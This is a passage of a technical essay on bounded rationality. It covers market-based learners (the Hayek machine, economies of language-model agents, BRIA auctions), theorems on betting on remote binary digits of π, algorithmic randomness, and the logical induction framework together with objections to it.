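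The experimental evidence for this is weak. Wilson's *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered* found that bid competition neither improved performance nor encouraged default hierarchies, but the experiments used a simplified classifier system that may not behave like the standard version.

### The Hayek machine

In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum designed a stricter economy, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Baum, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, argued that its prices would come to estimate future reward, and that a new agent could enter the market only if it had a higher expected utility than its direct competitors. ("Agents" here are the small programs that make up the system.)

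In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) trace the trouble with classifier systems to unclear ownership. When several rules are active at once and share a reward, a rule can profit just by being active at the right moment, even if its action does harm. The Hayek machine therefore auctions the whole world to one agent at a time. Each agent estimates the value of the state its actions would lead to and bids the smaller of that estimate and its wealth. The BRIA auction uses the same bidding rule.

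The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and then collects any reward and the next winner's bid. Agents that grow rich create mutated copies of themselves, and agents whose wealth falls below their starting capital disappear.

Baum and Durdanovic tested this on Blocks World, where the task is to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time among three other stacks, with a reward only at the end. Given a built-in function that counts the correctly placed blocks, the machine learned to copy stacks of 100 blocks almost every time, and its best run copied nearly 90% of stacks of 200. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence to do this. Without the function, the machine copied stacks of about 50. A neural network trained on an easier version of the task reached 8 blocks with the function and 4 without it. In the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour, the machine solved 15 of the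 40 commercial puzzles across its runs, while genetic programming, which evolves whole programs by mutation and recombination, solved none.

Changing the economic rules ruined these results. When the machine picked the winning bidder at random, with probability proportional to the bid, it never solved problems with more than six blocks. When new money entered from outside, the agents evolved to live off that money and stopped cooperating on the task.

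This failure does little damage in the BRIA auction, even though the auction brings in new money in every round, because the total allowance per round shrinks to 0. Overpromising hypotheses do fund their bids with the allowances, as H₂ does in the example. But the auction needs the allowances, because without one H₂ could lose everything after a few tests and never win again, and the agent would go on rejecting it without new evidence. The Hayek machine doesn't have to keep testing, so it can simply delete agents that fail.

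The Hayek machine can plan ahead, however, which BRIAs can't. In the paired rounds described earlier, "spend" yields 0.4 and "invest" yields 0 in the first round, and the second round yields 1 after investing or 0.4 after spending. If each pair is a separate task and the bidder in the second round bids exactly what it expects to get, an agent that invests receives 0 from the world and 1 from the next bidder. An agent that spends receives 0.4 from each, or 0.8 in total. Investing is more profitable, so the market favours it.

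### Economies of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt this kind of economy with language models. All agents in a population use the same model and differ in their prompts, which tell the model when to act and what to do. The highest bidder among the eligible agents acts and pays the previous winner, as in the Hayek machine. All agents pay a periodic rent. The system replaces bankrupt agents with either corrected versions or variations on the richest agents.

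Each agent's bid is fixed. A new agent bids slightly more than its highest competitor in the first auction it is eligible for, so it wins that auction and is tested at least once. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model choose the bids and using Holland's method of bidding a fraction of wealth, but fixed bids worked best.

They report gains on five kinds of task, though the headline figures overstate how well the method works. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a population of agents restricted to short answers went from 15.9% correct to 57.0% in its best run, but the mean was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single unrestricted agent with the same model. The results are better on a task of reducing the cost of moving data between cloud regions, where the economy reached an average cost of 673, against 930 for a program that evolves code without a market.

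The auction's contribution is also unclear. On questions about company filings, the full system averaged 52.5%. It averaged 48.0% without the auction, 33.5% without the variations on successful agents, and 26.0% without the corrected versions of failed agents. The test had only 20 questions, so the auction's 4.5 points amount to less than one question. Most of the improvement seems to come from replacing and revising agents, which the BRIA auction doesn't do because its list of hypotheses is fixed in advance.

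Qi and colleagues also prove that the highest surviving bid in a recurring situation ends up close to the value of the best available agent. The proof assumes that payoffs in that situation follow a stable pattern and that good new agents always have a chance of appearing. Theorem 1 needs neither assumption, but it doesn't cover rewards beyond the present round. In the economy of language models, an agent that bids below its true value survives only with some positive probability, because a few early losses may bankrupt it for good. In the BRIA auction, by contrast, a good hypothesis that loses everything early will eventually be able to bid again, because its allowances add up to infinity.

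## Betting on remote digits of pi

The auction shows that agents can meet the criterion. To see what such agents choose, Oesterheld and colleagues return to the kind of bet that troubled Savage. Each round t offers two options. One pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1, and the other pays a known amount xₜ between 0 and 1. The position of the digit doubles each round, from 1,024 in round 10 to more than 10^100 in round 333.

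If a theory assumes logical omniscience, its only recommendation is to compute the digit, then bet if it is 1 and take xₜ if it is 0. An agent that can't compute the digit should presumably treat it like a fair coin toss, betting when xₜ is below 1/2 and taking xₜ when it is above. The agent isn't told that the digits behave like coin tosses, so this policy has to follow from the criterion itself.

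### Three hypotheses about the digits

Suppose xₜ is 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.7 in even rounds, and half the digits are 1 in each kind of round. The sensible policy then averages 0.6, while always taking the sure payoff and always betting each average 0.5.

The first hypothesis recommends the sure payoff and promises xₜ. Its promises are always accurate, so the agent must come to estimate at least 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.7 in even ones, and to earn at least 0.5 on average. An agent that always takes the sure payoff earns exactly 0.5 on average, so this hypothesis alone isn't enough to make the agent bet.

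The second hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 1/2 − ε, for some small positive ε. With ε = 0.1, it promises 0.4. As long as the digits in the tested rounds average 1/2, its record rises by about 0.1 per test, so the agent again cannot reject it forever. The estimate in odd rounds must rise to 0.4, which raises the required average to 0.55, so the agent now has to bet in some of the odd rounds.

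The last step is to make ε smaller. With ε = 0.01, the required average is 0.595. The agent must cover such a hypothesis for every positive ε, so its average reward has to reach 0.6 in the limit. An agent that can't predict the digits can earn this only if the share of rounds in which it departs from the sensible policy shrinks to zero.

The promise has to be slightly below 1/2 because of chance fluctuations. If a hypothesis promised exactly 1/2, its record would fluctuate like the running score of a coin-tossing game. After 10,000 tests it would typically be within about 50 of 0, but over time it would keep reaching new lows, and the agent could reject the hypothesis at those times and still cover it. A margin of 0.01 adds 100 to the record over 10,000 tests and 10,000 over a million, when the typical fluctuation is only about 500.

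For general xₜ, by the same reasoning, the agent's average reward must be at least the average of max(1/2, xₜ). Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the agent must make the right choice with a frequency that approaches 1. This conclusion holds only if xₜ stays some distance away from 1/2. If xₜ = 1/2 + 1/(2t), an agent that always bets is wrong in every round but loses a total reward of only about 7.2 over the first million rounds, so the criterion doesn't rule it out.

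### Options with a guaranteed payoff

The argument about the first hypothesis works for any option whose payoff has a known floor. Theorem 3 of Oesterheld and colleagues assumes that every decision problem contains an option aₜ that yields at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it. If efficient computations can both pick out aₜ and work out Lₜ, then in the limit a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of the Lₜ. (These guarantees have nothing to do with the cumulative overestimation L(T), despite the letter.)

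To prove this, take the hypothesis that recommends aₜ and promises Lₜ. In every test the agent takes aₜ and receives at least Lₜ, so the record never falls below 0. Coverage therefore allows only a finite number of rejections, say k. In all other rounds the agent's estimate is at least Lₜ, and in the k exceptions it is too low by at most 1. Hence

L₁ + … + L_T ≤ e₁ + … + e_T + k.

The estimates add up to the rewards plus the cumulative overestimation. Dividing by T gives

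average reward ≥ average of the Lₜ − k/T − average overestimation.

As T grows, k/T goes to 0, and the average overestimation eventually stays below any positive margin. This proves the theorem.

The theorem implies nothing about the reward aₜ would have given in rounds when the agent chose another option, which is why it also applies in later cases where the environment predicts the agent. But it requires that an efficient rule can find aₜ. Suppose one option gives a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π, and the other gives 1 minus that digit. In each round, one of them gives 1, but the theorem guarantees the agent something close to 1 only if some efficient rule can identify which one.

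### Protection against sure loss

Theorem 3 gives BRIAs some protection against Dutch books. Suppose an agent begins each round with 0.5, and a bookmaker offers it a pair of tickets at 0.12 each. Each ticket pays 0.2 if it wins, one when a remote digit is 1 and the other when it is 0. The pair costs 0.24 and returns 0.2 whatever the digit is, so a buyer ends the round with 0.46. The agent can decline and keep 0.5. By the theorem, its average must reach at least 0.5, so the share of rounds in which it buys the pair must go to zero.

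A bookmaker who spreads the losing combination over many rounds does no better, because the theorem bounds the agent's average over all rounds. The theorem also covers a bookmaker who has calculated further than the agent and might offer bets only on digits already known to be 0. A BRIA that can always decline will lose money for a while and then turn down nearly all of these bets, even at odds that would be generous for a coin toss.

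This protection is weaker than the classical argument requires, because by that argument even a single sure loss is irrational. A BRIA may still buy the pair in every square-numbered round, and its total loss then grows without limit.

### Unpredictable payoffs

The bet on π has no useful guaranteed minimum payoff, because any given digit may be 0. Valuing it at 1/2 requires a sense in which a completely determined sequence can be random. Oesterheld and colleagues adapt a definition of randomness named after Richard von Mises, Abraham Wald and Alonzo Church (vMWC).

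Imagine a gambler who faces a sequence of payoffs y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, with supposed means μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. Before each payoff, the gambler decides whether to play that round. The sequence is random if no feasible way of choosing rounds gives an average different from the supposed one. More precisely, it is O(h(t))-boundedly vMWC random with means μₜ if, for every infinite set S of rounds that a program can decide in O(h(t)) time from the available information,

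(1/n) × (sum of yₜ − μₜ over the first n rounds in S) → 0 as n → ∞.

The published definition omits the factor 1/n, which must be a mistake. With binary payoffs and means of 1/2, each term is either 1/2 or −1/2, so without the factor the sum could never converge and no such sequence would count as random. The proof that uses the definition divides by the number of rounds.

The time bound is essential for π, because a program with unlimited time could compute every digit and select only the rounds in which it is 1. The available information matters too, since the description of an option may reveal a digit. Suppose whoever sets the sure payoff knows the digit, and offers 0.4 when it is 0 and 0.6 when it is 1. An agent that bets whenever xₜ is below 1/2 then loses every bet. The digits are not random given the offers, and H contains a hypothesis that bets exactly when the offer is 0.6. This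 hypothesis can promise 1 in those rounds and 0.4 in the others, and a BRIA has to earn at least as much on average.

Theorem 4 says that a BRIA learns to value unpredictable payoffs at their means. Let the agent run in O(h(t)) time and cover all efficiently computable hypotheses. Suppose that the payoffs of aₜ, in the rounds when the agent takes it, are O(h(t))-boundedly vMWC random with efficiently computable means μₜ. Then in the limit the agent's average reward is at least the average of the μₜ. (An efficient rule must also be able to pick out aₜ, as in Theorem 3. The statement of Theorem 4 leaves this out, but the proof needs it.)

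The proof follows the second hypothesis about π. Fix ε > 0 and consider the hypothesis that recommends aₜ and promises max(μₜ − ε, 0). Suppose the agent rejects this hypothesis infinitely often.

1. Coverage requires the hypothesis's record to go to minus infinity over the rounds of rejection. A finite number of tests can't do that, so the test set is infinite. The proof can ignore any tests in which the hypothesis promises 0.
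2. The agent can list its tests within its own time bound. The test set is therefore one of the sets S in the definition of randomness.
3. Over the tests, the average of rₜ − μₜ goes to 0, so the average of reward minus promise goes to ε. The record then rises without limit.

This contradicts step 1, so the agent rejects the hypothesis only finitely often. For every ε > 0, its estimate is at least μₜ − ε from some round on. Since the agent must not overestimate, its rewards must reach the same level.

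### Who must be unable to predict the digits

Step 2 works only because the payoffs are random relative to the agent's time bound h. Randomness relative to the smaller bound g on the hypotheses would not be enough. By Theorem 2, a BRIA generally needs more time than its hypotheses, so it might be able to predict some sequences that none of them can.

Suppose xₜ is always 0.3 and the agent can compute the digits, but no hypothesis can predict them. The agent could take the sure 0.3 in nearly every round, estimate its reward at very slightly more than 0.3, and test the bet only on digits it knows to be 0. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 1/2 − ε then fails every test. The agent satisfies the criterion with an average reward of 0.3, although it would average 0.5 by always betting and 0.65 by betting only when it knows the digit is 1.

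The order of quantifiers in the theorem rules this out. The theorem first fixes the agent and its time bound, then requires that no selection within that bound can beat the mean. The extra demand can be small, because the auction needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses. But a designer who gives the agent much more computation than its hypotheses must make a correspondingly stronger assumption about the digits.

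### Lotteries and martingales

Time bounds are unnecessary when the payoffs are truly random. Theorem 8 covers payoffs drawn independently from distributions with efficiently computable means, and its conclusion holds with probability 1. The proof uses the law of large numbers instead of the vMWC assumption, and it works however powerful the agent is, because computation doesn't help predict an independent draw. For example, a BRIA that repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and a 70% chance of 0.9 must come to earn at least 0.63 on average, the expected value of the lottery. The theory therefore recovers expected-reward maximisation in cases where the agent can compute the expectations.

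Theorem 9 reaches a similar result for binary payoffs from a different definition of randomness, named after Claus-Peter Schnorr. Here the gambler also decides how much to stake. A martingale is a rule d that gives the gambler's capital after each finite string w of digits, never lets it go negative, and makes every bet fair:

d(w) = ½·d(w followed by 0) + ½·d(w followed by 1).

A sequence is random in this sense for a given time bound if no martingale computable within that bound makes the gambler's capital grow beyond every limit. By the theorem, if an option's payoffs are random in this sense for the agent's time bound, a BRIA earns at least 1/2 on average.

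The proof constructs a winning gambler from any agent that undervalues the bet. If a BRIA's average keeps falling below 1/2 by some fixed margin, it must be rejecting a hypothesis that promises slightly less than 1/2, and justifying the rejection requires tests in which 0 comes up too often. The gambler stakes a small fraction of their capital on 0 in each of those test rounds and doesn't bet in the others. With a stake of 10%, 1,000 tests with 550 zeros and 450 ones multiply the capital by 1.1^550 × 0.9^450, or about 150. With 10,000 tests in the same proportions, the capital would grow by a factor of more than 10^21.

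### What is known about the digits of pi

Whether these theorems apply to π depends on facts about π that nobody has proved. People usually ask whether π is normal. A number is normal in base b if every block of k digits occurs with limiting frequency 1/b^k, so in base 2 half the digits would be 1 and a quarter of adjacent pairs would be 11. The computed digits look normal. In *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π*, Trueb (2016) counted all blocks of up to three digits in 22.4 trillion decimal digits and 18.7 trillion base-16 digits, and found nothing unusual. Each base-16 digit stands for four binary digits, so the base-16 count is directly relevant to the bets.

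A more recent test uses the record computation of π, which reached 314 trillion decimal digits. In *Can π generate itself?* (2026), Razeto and Rossi cut the digits into blocks and read each block as a point in a square. About π/4 of random points should land inside a quarter circle drawn in the square. From 22.4 trillion points they estimated π as 3.14159313, with a standard error of 0.00000035. The estimate is 1.4 standard errors from the true value, a difference that random points could easily produce.

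Proving that π is normal "remains a formidable problem", according to *On Normality Preserving Operations* (2026). OpenAI recently proved that π has irrationality exponent 2, which means that fractions approximate π about as well as they do almost any other number. Cook (2026) explains the result in *Irrationality exponent of π*. It implies that a run of identical binary digits starting after a remote position n can't be much longer than n, but it doesn't establish how often each digit occurs.

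Even if pi is normal, that wouldn't settle the matter, because the bets use only positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which make up a vanishing share of all digits. Replacing all of those digits with 0 would leave a normal number normal, but the bet would never pay. The 314 trillion decimal digits correspond to about a quadrillion binary digits, and only 49 of these are bet on. Normal numbers can also be easy to predict. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) give the example of Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order.

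The assumption that matters is that a program can't predict the 2^t-th digit in the time available in round t. In 1989 the Borwein brothers, both mathematicians, claimed that finding one binary digit of π could be no easier than computing all the earlier ones, as *History of the formulas and algorithms for pi* (2008) recounts. A computer search then turned up a formula that proved them wrong, now called BBP after Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe (one of the brothers was among its discoverers):

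π = sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of (1/16^k) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)].

Zudilin (2024), in *A BBP-style computation for π in base 5*, explains the method with a simpler series for the natural logarithm of 2, the sum of 1/(n·2^n) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Multiplying the series by 2^100 and keeping only the fractional part gives the binary digits from digit 101 onward. The term for n = 7 becomes 2^93/7. Although 2^93 has 28 decimal digits, only its remainder on division by 7 affects the fractional part. Repeated squaring finds that remainder, which is 1, in a few steps without computing the full number. Terms beyond n = 100 shrink so fast that only a few of them are needed.

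This shortcut saves a lot of memory, but not enough time to help with the bets. The running time for the n-th binary digit is still essentially linear in n, according to *The Two Quadrillionth Bit of Pi is 0!* (2010), which used the method on a computer cluster to find the digit in its title. That digit lies between those for rounds 50 and 51. Since n = 2^t, the work roughly doubles every round. If hypotheses may use on the order of t³ steps, they have about a million steps in round 100, but the method needs around 10^30.

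A faster method may exist. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no result on whether a program can guess the n-th digit better than chance in less than O(n) time. For irrational numbers such as √2, *Computing Bits of Algebraic Numbers* (2011) reports finding neither a method that runs in time polynomial in the length of n, as the bets would require, nor any substantial proof that the task is hard.

Proving that no polynomial-time program can predict these digits of π would probably be difficult, because it would also prove the much more general statement P ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory but not in polynomial time. The same paper describes a result by Yap that a program can find the n-th binary digit of π with memory proportional to log n, which for these bets is proportional to t. If no polynomial-time program can predict the digits,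 then finding them is such a problem.

### If a shortcut exists

The criterion requires different choices if some hypothesis in H can compute the digits, because it doesn't assume that they behave like coin tosses. Suppose the sure payoff xₜ is always 0.6 and half the digits are 1. The hypothesis bets and promises 1 when the digit is 1, and otherwise takes the sure payoff and promises 0.6. The payoff always matches the promise, so by the argument for Theorem 3 a BRIA must average at least 0.8. If no hypothesis could compute the digits, it would only have to average 0.6.

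An imperfect shortcut has a smaller effect. Suppose xₜ is 0.5, and an efficient rule guesses 1 in half the rounds and is right in 60% of them. Suppose also that this accuracy holds in whichever of those rounds the agent chooses for its tests. A hypothesis can bet in those rounds, promising just under 0.6, and take the sure payoff in the rest. This raises the average that a BRIA must reach from 0.5 to 0.55. The agent doesn't need a proof that the rule works, because its tests provide evidence that it does.

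## Putting a probability on an unproved statement: logical induction

A BRIA can learn to bet sensibly on remote digits of π without assigning them probabilities, because it estimates only the reward of the option it takes. Estimating how likely a mathematical statement is to be true requires a different theory, and logical induction is the most developed one.

In 2016, *Logical Induction* gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, as an example of a statement with "quite a bit of evidence" but no proof. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. Before then, a mathematician might reasonably have given it a probability of 0.9 and raised this when a related result came out, but the standard rules of probability don't allow either step.

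### Why coherence is too much to ask

Those rules, applied to statements in a formal theory, amount to a condition called coherence. Every theorem must have probability 1. If the theory proves that two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true must be the sum of their probabilities. If the theory proves the Riemann hypothesis, a coherent agent is therefore certain of it from the start. The agent is also certain of every digit of π, since a record of the computation is a proof of the result. Coherent probabilities thus describe what a reasoner might believe after unlimited time to think.

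In 2012 Abram Demski proposed a way to approach them gradually. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. It draws programs at random, with short ones more likely, and reads each program's output as a list of statements. It accepts the list if it is consistent with everything accepted so far, and discards it otherwise. Repeating this forever produces a theory that settles every statement, and a statement's probability is the chance that this theory includes it. No program can finish the process, but a program can approximate these probabilities ever more closely.

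This makes the probabilities coherent in the limit, which is too weak to be much use. An agent could give a statement probability 0.01 until it finds a proof, and 1 from then on. Its beliefs would converge to the right values but be no help before the proof, when they are needed. *Logical Induction* points out a similar weakness in a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano, which, like Hacking's, lets the agent disregard any implication it has not yet proved.

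Inductive coherence also constrains the agent's probabilities before it has found the relevant proofs. Suppose a program can quickly write down an endless series of triples of statements, and the theory proves that exactly one statement in each triple is true. The probabilities that the agent gives to the nth triple in round n must then have a sum that approaches 1, even if the proofs get longer so fast that the agent never catches up with them. Two lesser conditions require the probability of a contradiction to go to 0, and probabilities to converge along any quickly listed series in which each statement implies the next. The conditions on triples and contradictions together imply that theorems a program can list quickly must get probabilities approaching 1, because a theorem and two contradictions make up such a triple.

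This was an advance, but none of the conditions concerns how often statements of a given kind turn out to be true, so they give no direct reason to assign probability 1/2 to a distant binary digit of π being 1.

### The criterion

*Logical Induction* replaces such lists of conditions with a single one, based on a market. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the agent's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell shares. Roughly, the agent's prices are acceptable if nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. The full definition has five parts:

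- The deductive process is a program that produces a finite set Dₙ of proved statements each day. The sets only grow. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- The prices Pₙ(φ) are numbers between 0 and 1, one for each statement φ on each day n. A program must be able to compute them.
- A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day, for finitely many statements. It must write its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders may depend on all prices up to that day, but only continuously, so that a small enough change in price changes the orders only slightly.
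- A plausible world on day n is a way of labelling every statement true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. It may contain contradictions that the deductive process has not yet exposed.
- The trader's value in a world is its cash plus what its shares are worth there. The trader exploits the prices if its values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, are bounded below but not bounded above.

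A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. This is a weaker version of the Dutch book test, in which the bookmaker must be efficient and keep winning forever.

### A pricing mistake and how to exploit it

Suppose a slow program outputs either 0 or 1 on every input, but the only way to prove this for input n is to run the program on n, which the deductive process finishes doing on day 2n. On every day n, the agent prices "the output on input n is 0" at 0.4 and "the output on input n is 1" at 0.5. One share of each costs 0.9 in total, and the pair will be worth 1 once the program has run.

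A trader that buys a pair every day does not exploit these prices. By day 100, it has earned 0.1 on each of 50 settled pairs, but it has paid 45 for 50 pairs that are still open. In some plausible world, both statements in every open pair are false, and the trader's value is 5 − 45 = −40. This worst-case value falls without limit as the trader keeps buying.

A trader can instead buy only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each pair has settled before the trader buys the next.

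| Day | Profit on settled pairs | Lowest plausible value after buying | Highest plausible value after buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

This trader never risks more than 0.9, and its profit grows forever, though very slowly. Because it exploits these prices, they can't come from a logical inductor. An inductor's two prices for input n must add up to nearly 1 by day n, long before the program finishes running.

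The patient trader trades on an inconsistency between two prices, without any information about what the program will output. In most methods of combining expert advice, the experts make predictions, but here a trader can improve the prices by using one fact about how statements relate.

### A sentence about its own price

The continuity requirement matters when statements refer to the prices. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 1/2", which logicians can construct with the technique Gödel used for his incompleteness theorem. If its price that day is 0.4, the sentence is true, and anyone who buys a share gains 0.6. If its price is 0.6, the sentence is false, and anyone who sells a share gains 0.6. At exactly 1/2 the sentence is also false, so selling is still profitable.

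If a trader could buy at every price below 1/2 and sell at every other price, the agent could not set a price at which the trader does nothing. This is ruled out because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. A trader may buy one share at 0.49 and sell one at 0.51, but at some price in between it must not trade. For example, a trader that buys 100 × (0.5 − p) shares at price p, where a negative number means selling, does nothing at 0.5.

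Traders can make the switch steeper from one day to the next, which pushes the price ever closer to 1/2. *Logical Induction* proves that the price of χₙ on day n converges to 1/2, and that replacing the threshold of 1/2 with 0.8 makes it converge to 0.8. The sentence is true on days when the price ends up slightly below the threshold, and false on the others. No efficient trader can predict which will happen well enough to profit. After day n, anyone can check whether χₙ is true by looking up the old price, and the later prices of χₙ go to 0 or 1.

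### The algorithm

A logical inductor exists for every deductive process, and the proof gives a program that computes one. The program simulates traders and sets each day's prices so that the traders together can't gain much.

The program first builds a list of all efficient traders by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit counts as making no trade. On day n, the first n traders on the list take part.

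Next it makes a copy of each trader for every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales down the copy's orders so that it can never lose more than b in any plausible world. A trader that exploits the prices has a limit on its losses, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original would.

All the copies then merge into a single trading firm. The copy of the kth trader with budget b has weight 1/2^(k+b), which limits the firm's total possible loss to 2. If any trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too. Suppose the copy of the third trader with a budget of 2 gains 3,200. Its weight is 1/32, so it adds 100 to the firm's gains. The other copies lose at most 2 in total, so the firm gains at least 98.

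The last step, the market maker, sets prices that the firm cannot exploit. To see that such prices exist, consider an adjustment that adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices (or subtracts the number it would sell) and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Because the firm's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0, and neither kind of trade can make money. For example, if the firm would buy 0.7 − p shares of a statement at price p, the adjustment leaves a price of 0.7 unchanged, and the firm doesn't trade at that price.

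The program can only approximate the fixed point, so it chooses fractions close enough that the firm gains at most 1/2ⁿ on day n. The firm's total gain is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The firm therefore doesn't exploit the prices, so no efficient trader does either.

The logical inductor needs an enormous amount of computation. Its market maker tries one list of prices after another, checking each against every way of labelling the traded statements true or false. With only 100 statements there are about 10^30 labellings. The BRIA auction needs far less computation, since it takes only slightly longer than the hypotheses it runs. The inductor is also hard to interpret. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that the way it updates its beliefs "is not very transparent".

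### What an inductor learns

The main properties of logical inductors all follow from the one criterion. The proofs show that if the prices lacked a given property, some efficient trader could make unlimited money from the fault, which the criterion rules out.

**Convergence.** The price of each statement converges. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 0.2 each time. In the limit, the prices are coherent, and they equal 0 only for statements the theory refutes and 1 only for statements it proves. If the price of a statement that the theory never refutes fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on. It would spend less than 1 in total while its number of shares grew without limit, and at every stage there would be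 a plausible world in which those shares pay out.

**Patterns before proofs.** If a program can quickly write down an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. *Logical Induction* compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

The consistency of arithmetic illustrates this result and its limit. If arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, an inductor's price on day n for "arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n increases. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the price of the general statement "arithmetic is consistent" approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1.

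Suppose the statements in a quickly listed series are true with frequency p. Suppose also that no efficient way of selecting statements, even one that uses the market prices, picks out a subseries with a different frequency of true statements. Then the price of the nth statement on day n converges to p. For example, if the 2ⁿ-th binary digit of π is unpredictable in this sense, the price of "this digit is 1" converges to 1/2.

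This is stronger than what a BRIA has to achieve with the same digits, since a BRIA may keep making mistakes in rare rounds forever. An inductor's price can be wrong by more than 0.01 only finitely many times. If such errors never stopped, a trader could wait for the rare days when they occur, earn a little on each, and make an unlimited total.

**Calibration.** Among statements priced near 0.8 on the day in question, if the share that are true converges, it converges to about 0.8. The condition is necessary because large groups of statements can be true or false together. Suppose statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group has its own unpredictable digit that determines whether all its statements are true or all are false. The right price for each statement is 1/2. But if the fifth group is true, at least 90% of the first 11,111 statements are true, and if the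 sixth is then false, at most 10% of the first 111,111 are. In this case, an inductor's record looks badly calibrated most of the time even though its prices are right.

An inductor learns what its own prices are. Suppose a series of claims such as "today's price of this statement is between 0.6 and 0.7" can be listed quickly. As the series goes on, the same-day price approaches 1 for claims that are true by a clear margin and 0 for claims that are false by a clear margin.

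Today's price of a statement approaches the inductor's expectation of its later price. If the inductor gives equal chances to a later price of 0.9 and one of 0.5, today's price should be about 0.7. The inductor also relies on its later prices in a stronger sense. Conditional on the later price being above 0.95, today's price is roughly 0.95 or more, even if the unconditional price is low.

This deference needs a qualification for sentences like χₙ. Given that the price of χₙ on day n will be at least 1/2, χₙ is false, so an earlier self should value it at 0 rather than defer. The theorem therefore uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. Given only that the price on day n will be very close to 1/2, the earlier self values χₙ at about 1/2.

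### Objections

The most practical objection is that none of these results has a useful deadline. If all of an inductor's prices were set to 0 on day 23, it would still be an inductor, because changing prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether the criterion is met. A better algorithm can't fully fix this. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement and any margin, a day after which the statement's price stays within that margin of 1 if the statement is provable. Then a program could decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while also checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is still too low after the deadline. One of these searches must succeed, since unprovable statements have limiting prices below 1. But no program can decide provability, so no program can compute such deadlines.

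*Logical Induction* defends the algorithm as an ideal to learn from, and compares it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weights all computable hypotheses by simplicity. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. The comparison shows that an impractical theory can be worth having, but not that this one will lead to a practical method. The 2016 paper left that as an untested empirical question.

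A related complaint is that the criterion is too demanding. An inductor must eventually learn every pattern that any polynomial-time trader could exploit, including patterns that nobody cares about. The same construction works with a smaller class of traders, such as those that run in linear time, though the guarantees are then weaker. Even with a smaller class, a person who wants odds on one conjecture by Friday can't direct the inductor's effort to that conjecture, so Savage's question about when to stop computing remains unanswered.

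The limiting prices do not themselves satisfy the criterion, even though the theory's guarantees mostly concern the limit. An inductor's prices must be computable. The limiting prices equal 1 for exactly the provable statements, so a program that could compute them to any precision could, together with a search for proofs, decide provability. The limiting prices are also coherent, which makes them the beliefs of the agent who was certain of the Riemann hypothesis from the start. The criterion can reasonably exclude them because it is meant to judge an agent while it is still thinking. It requires good prices on day n for the nth statement, before the proof arrives.

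Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction ignores the structure of statements about "some" and "every" number. They go too far in claiming that it reveals nothing about how "this number has the property" relates to "some number has the property". If the deductive process includes the usual axioms of logic, it proves that the first statement implies the second, and the prices come to respect this.

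However, a logical inductor can come to reject every instance of a claim without rejecting the general claim. In the case of the consistency of arithmetic, the price of "this number encodes a proof of a contradiction" goes to 0 for each number, while the price of "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction" stays above 0. One might want an agent to reject a general claim whenever it has rejected every instance, but *Logical Induction* points out that no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

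Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different kind of share. The holder of a share in "some number has the property" may choose any finite set of numbers and exchange the share for one in "a number in this set has the property". For a claim about every number, the opponent chooses the set. This ties the general claim to its instances, but it removes traders' incentive to bid the price up to their own probability, so the prices are harder to interpret as beliefs.

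They also object that an inductor depends on one chosen theory and can't explain why anyone should trust that theory. They would prefer a market in which formal theories earn trust by making money. This objection has a partial answer. If set theory is consistent, an inductor that sees only proofs from ordinary arithmetic still learns to expect that no proof of any given length, even an infeasible one, will derive a contradiction from set theory's stronger axioms. That is evidence that a theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

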